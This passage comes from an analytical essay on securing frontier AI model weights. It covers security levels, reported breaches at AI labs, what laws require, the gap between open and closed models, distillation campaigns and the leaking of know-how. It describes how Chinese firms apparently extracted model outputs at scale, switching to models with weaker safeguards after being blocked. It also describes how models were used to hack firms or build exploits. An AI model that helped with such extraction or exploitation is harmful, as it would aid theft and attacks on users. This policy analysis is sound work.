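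If the same 200-fold slowdown applied on top of the 100-kilobyte limit, the theft would take over sixty years. The experiments do not establish this, because they used models far smaller than frontier models. The method also covers only one route, so it does not stop someone from stealing a backup, and it fails if attackers control the checking server too. Rinberg and colleagues offer it as a way to get from SL3 to SL4 and as groundwork for SL5. One of them works at Anthropic, whose roadmap names "provable inference" as one of two long-term security research projects.

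### How far the companies have to go

In 2024 Nevo and colleagues judged that SL5 was not yet possible and that companies would need help from national security agencies to reach it. Thiergart and colleagues think companies can be ready by 2028 or 2029. Even if they are right, by Anthropic's estimate automated research may come a year or more before that.

Anthropic doubts the central part of the design. In May 2026 it wrote that early discussions had left it "skeptical that isolated networks are a feasible path forward" within one to two years, when it thinks powerful AI may arrive. It also moved the deadline for the first phase of its long-term security research from May 15 to September 30, to free staff for a long list of more ordinary improvements, due by July 2027, that it expected to do more for safety in the meantime. That is reasonable for a company with many smaller weaknesses to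 fix, but it leaves less time for the slow work that SL5 requires.

On December 4, 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to hackers working for China and other states. According to Faisal, two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that both companies were at or just below SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anthropic disputed the newspaper's description of the assessments and said RAND had carried them out without access to its internal systems. Reuters could not verify the report.

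Anthropic has a point, because outsiders can miss defences that a company keeps secret. But it does not claim that it can stop the strongest attackers. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post about that document on the security blog ai.rud.is, reports that the company designed its protections for criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. The protections do not cover sophisticated insiders or state hackers who combine previously unknown flaws. Anthropic says that no frontier developer can stop such attackers. RAND's SL3 is meant to deal with insiders, so the company's account fits a rating of just under SL3 fairly well.

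Anthropic also expects the problem to get harder, because it is adding computing power at providers whose security varies and attackers' abilities are improving faster than its defences. It is also making it harder to misuse its models or copy their abilities through normal access, which makes stealing the weights more attractive. Its dependence on outside providers had already drawn criticism in *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, a post on the forum LessWrong that asks whether employees of Amazon and Google should count among the possible thieves.

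Researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI with the help of Anthropic's Claude, CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reports. They were taking part in a bug-hunting programme, according to Rao's *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (2026). Harjas writes that they took over two employees' accounts, and concludes that a state could easily steal the companies' secrets. A state may well be able to, but control of two accounts does not by itself give anyone the weights.

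In the other incident, contractors at Anthropic's suppliers exploited a flaw to get a key to several models, including the powerful Mythos Preview, which they could access for about two weeks. Nobody took any weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic learned of the breach only from an outside tip in April 2026 and then contained it within 90 minutes.

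### What the law requires and who would pay

The main laws on frontier AI require some protection for weights but do not specify how strong it must be. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that includes how they secure the weights of unreleased models. They must report a theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. Under that rule, a developer would not have to tell California if a foreign intelligence agency copied a model and nobody was hurt.

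The European Union's AI Act requires "adequate" cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, under which they state which attackers they intend to stop and report a theft of weights within five days. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has published a template framework based mainly on the code and partly on SB 53. METR says it does not believe the template reduces risks to acceptable levels.

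Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) proposed stricter rules. Large developers would have to maintain a security programme against outsiders and insiders, test it regularly with simulated attacks and tell the government what kinds of weakness they found. They would also have to report any theft of a covered model's weights within 15 days of discovering it, even if no one had been harmed. The proposal asks for protection "scaled to the consequences of compromise" but does not name a security level either.

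Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the *Financial Times* that the companies could do much more and should be required to. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026) warns that stronger security could be very costly for them. A developer pays the whole cost of protecting its weights but would suffer only part of the damage from a theft, so it has reason to spend too little. A law covering every American developer would remove the fear of falling behind domestic rivals, but not Chinese ones.

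Some of the cost would probably fall on others. Chip makers would have to redesign their products, and the government might have to vet staff. The task force's plan lets a company put off the largest disruption to its daily research until it decides to switch to SL5. But the company would have to pay for the buildings and hardware years earlier, before it knew whether it would need them.

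## The case that guarding weights achieves little or is the wrong aim

Some critics say that guarding weights achieves little because dangerous abilities spread without theft. Even perfect security at one company would not stop another from building a similar model and publishing it. Other critics accept that restriction can work for a time but think governments should focus on preparing for abilities that will spread anyway.

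### How far open-weight models trail

The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) estimates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind the best closed models on December 3, 2026. Raschka took Kimi's score on an index that puts models from different years on one scale, then looked up when a publicly available closed model had first scored as high. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had done so at the start of September. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4, and it grows daily until a better open model comes out. Several earlier flagship open models were roughly two to six months behind at launch.

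Open models trail further behind closed ones in hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, led open models on the research group's cybersecurity index in October 2026, with a score that closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute got a similar result for the previous version, GLM-5.2, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it. The institute also tested it on simulated company networks, one of which takes 32 steps to break into and would take a human expert about 20 hours. There it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months.

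These figures probably understate what a thief would gain. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models trail closed ones by four to six months on tests whose questions are public, but by eight to ten months on private ones, perhaps because developers prepare their open models for the tests they can see. Raschka counts only closed models that the public can use, and notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. A state that stole an unreleased model such as Anthropic's Model 2 could therefore gain much more than three months.

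A terrorist group needs a model that is good enough for its plan, not the best one. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* cites tests by the non-profit SaferAI in which the open-weight model GLM-5.2 was a few months behind leading closed models on hacking and biology, and refused none of the risky tasks. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year. If an open model can do what the group wants, the group has no reason to steal a closed one. In that case, security at American companies protects little without something like the ban that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose on releasing the weights of models with virologist-level skills.

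### Copying a model through its answers

A developer can also copy some of a model's abilities without its weights, by a method called distillation. The developer sends a strong "teacher" model many questions, saves the answers, and trains a "student" model to produce similar ones. If the answers include worked solutions to maths problems, for example, the student learns to write them too. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Limits on outgoing data do not prevent another developer from copying a model this way, because distillation needs only the text that any customer receives.

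The main public accusation is a September 2026 advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...*. The agencies say DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai have taken billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness", often through resellers that hide who the customer is. They call distillation the core of the firms' strategy, "not merely a supplement".

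The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that none of the six responded to requests for comment, and adds that being aware of an activity is not the same as directing it. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded and credited the country's "technological self-reliance and strength".

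Moonshot had already answered an earlier version of the charge. In July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said the company had drawn on Anthropic's Fable to develop its Kimi K3 model. Randy Xia of Moonshot replied that Fable came out on July 1 and K3 on July 15, and joked that training a frontier model in 15 days must be a Guinness record (华尔街见闻, *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*). But Raschka's figures imply that Fable 5 was public by about June 9, five weeks before K3. Developers can also add distilled data late in training, so the dates don't rule out distillation. Moonshot has also attributed K3's improvement to its own architecture (佘, 2026, *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*), and outside researchers questioned the evidence at the time (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

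The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3. But both came out months after the original R1, so they could have contributed only to later updates.

The evidence that Chinese firms distil on a large scale is stronger than the evidence that they depend on it. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to Alibaba alone. It can see the traffic, but it also has a commercial interest in stopping competitors. Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks distillation is unlikely to be the main reason Chinese firms keep up. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), she calls Chinese AI scientists "genuinely innovative" and says public information does not settle how much distillation helps them. 佘 points out that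 Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro improved on K3 after American companies had tightened their defences. This is some evidence that Moonshot does not depend on distillation, but the company could have been using answers it had collected earlier.

A distilled copy is also usually weaker than its teacher. Toner told the Senate that distillation can shorten or replace some stages of development but cannot be used to steal a whole model. Kratsios wrote in an April memo that the copies lack the full capabilities of the American originals but sell for less (Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026)).

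A weaker copy may still be dangerous. In Anthropic's experiments, distillation helped a student model acquire dangerous skills in biology or hacking even when the answers collected from the teacher model contained little about either subject. The teacher's safeguards did not carry over to the student.

Restricting access to a model does seem to help prevent distillation. Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil its Mythos models, which are not open to the public. According to Anthropic, Z.ai tried to extract Fable's hacking skills before releasing GLM-5.3 but gave up because of the safeguards. Its staff then turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, which they thought had weaker protection. A careful developer can therefore prevent its own model's skills from being copied, but others can still try to get similar skills from other models.

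### Why know-how is harder to guard than a file

A rival can also build a strong model of its own if it learns how the leaders build theirs. In a July 2026 RAND study, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues examine what they call algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. With the help of 20 experts, they identify 44 routes by which this knowledge can escape and define five levels of protection, parallel to those for weights.

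Unlike a file of weights, an insight may exist in code, documents, chat messages and the heads of everyone who uses it. Some of the most valuable insights are very short. Participants in RAND's workshop said the central idea of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call. A connection slow enough to delay the theft of a terabyte of weights for months would still transmit a sentence immediately. The experts rated human routes, including careless talk and recruitment by spies, as highly feasible even for the weakest class of attacker.

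Toner's testimony gives two examples of such losses. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and took details of how the company develops its technology. In January 2026 a court convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of taking confidential files, many about Google's AI chips.

RAND's main remedy is compartmentalisation, dividing up the work so that few people know a complete method. The two lowest security levels are ordinary good practice. The third adds formal classification of secrets and a programme against insider threats. At the top two, a company might need shielded buildings, government-style vetting, and limits on where researchers travel and whom they talk to. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect these rules to disrupt work more than equivalent protection for weights, because they apply to daily conversation as well as to a file.

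A terrorist group would find stolen know-how a poor substitute for weights, because a copied model works immediately, whereas a training method is useful only to somebody with the chips, data and engineers to apply it. A state with its own AI industry has all of these, and it can use one good method to improve every later model. Leaks of know-how therefore weaken the case for guarding weights against superpowers more than the case for guarding them against terrorists. Securing weights still has some value against both. Weights can reveal some of the methods behind them, so RAND treats protecting them as a precondition for protecting insights.

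### Resilience instead of restriction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that governments should make society more resilient to misuse and rely less on nonproliferation. They say the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and well-funded organisations can afford the training, so keeping models scarce would take unprecedented international coordination. They also think scarcity creates new dangers, because if a few companies supply everybody, a flaw in one model affects every product built on it.

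Some critics of guarding weights would put many of the defences where the harm occurs. A model can't distinguish a marketer's request for a persuasive email from a fraudster's, but an email filter can still catch the fraudulent email when it arrives.

According to RAND's figures, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that trend continued, matching a model that cost $100 million to train would cost about $1.6 million four years later, even if chips got no cheaper. Officials who wanted to keep the model's abilities scarce would therefore have to watch a steadily growing number of developers.

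Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, and Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Toner's centre, criticised the nuclear model itself in a 2025 essay. They argue that AI is a general-purpose technology with uses throughout the economy, so it poorly fits a regime designed around one kind of weapon and a few scarce materials. They prefer rules for particular sectors and uses. This is a good argument against treating every capable model like a bomb, but it has less force against Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who would not restrict most open-weight models.

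Restricting weights also has drawbacks for ordinary users. An open letter in July 2026 supported open weights, and even the AI Security Institute, which worries about their misuse, lists benefits. Users can run an open model privately, adapt it to their needs and rely on it not to change, and some safety research requires access to the weights.

Resilience is hard to build, and the time it takes depends on the threat. A software company can write a fix in days. A government preparing for an engineered pathogen needs vaccine factories, stocks of protective equipment and better ventilation, all of which take years. If an open model good enough to help make such a pathogen appeared next spring, most of those defences would be far from ready.

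Toner takes a position between the two camps. In a 2025 essay, *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse*, she accepts that most abilities will eventually spread, but notes that they take time to become widely available after first appearing at the frontier. She calls this interval an "adaptation buffer" and wants governments to use it to strengthen defences. Under her argument, securing weights would help preserve the buffer, a more modest aim than permanent containment. Distillation and open development erode the buffer over months, while a theft could end it in a day and give the thief the full model. Toner told the Senate that weights are widely considered developers' highest priority to protect.

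### What the Mythos delay bought

Anthropic tried something close to this in April 2026 with Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It withheld the model from the public and gave it to selected firms and maintainers of widely used software, so they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of serious flaws.

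The security company AISLE soon replied that much smaller models could find many of the same flaws. It took examples that Anthropic had publicised, isolated the relevant code and showed it to small, cheap models, including open-weight ones. All eight models it tried found a prominent flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the models didn't have to search for the flawed code. A real attacker has to pick out one bad function among many thousands of sound ones, then turn the flaw into a working attack. Still, the result suggests that a skilled team with good search tools could do part of this work with models anyone can download.

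Independent tests support the view that Mythos was a real advance. The AI Security Institute counts it and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which also appeared in April, among the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen. It warned that the gap of four to seven months it had measured did not predict whether open models would repeat those jumps. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found GLM-5.2 "still significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models" in hacking. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* therefore went too far if its title meant that restriction had achieved nothing.

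Still, the head start was limited. GPT-5.5 was open to customers, and the three US agencies say Z.ai had collected billions of tokens of its output by the middle of the year. Contractors had also gained access to Mythos itself for about two weeks. By October, GLM-5.3 matched the closed models of March or April on Epoch AI's index, and Mythos had appeared at about the same time as those models. The index score doesn't establish that GLM-5.3 can do everything Mythos could, but defenders who had planned on a year's head start would have been wrong.

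Whether those months were useful depends on how fast people repair their software. Epoch AI tested this in October with Firefox, whose developers publish the code of a security fix before the update reaches users, so an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases. The attacks cost roughly $1,000 each and needed only one click from the victim. Finding flaws early with a restricted model can therefore leave users worse off for a time if the developer publishes the fix but is slow to deliver it.
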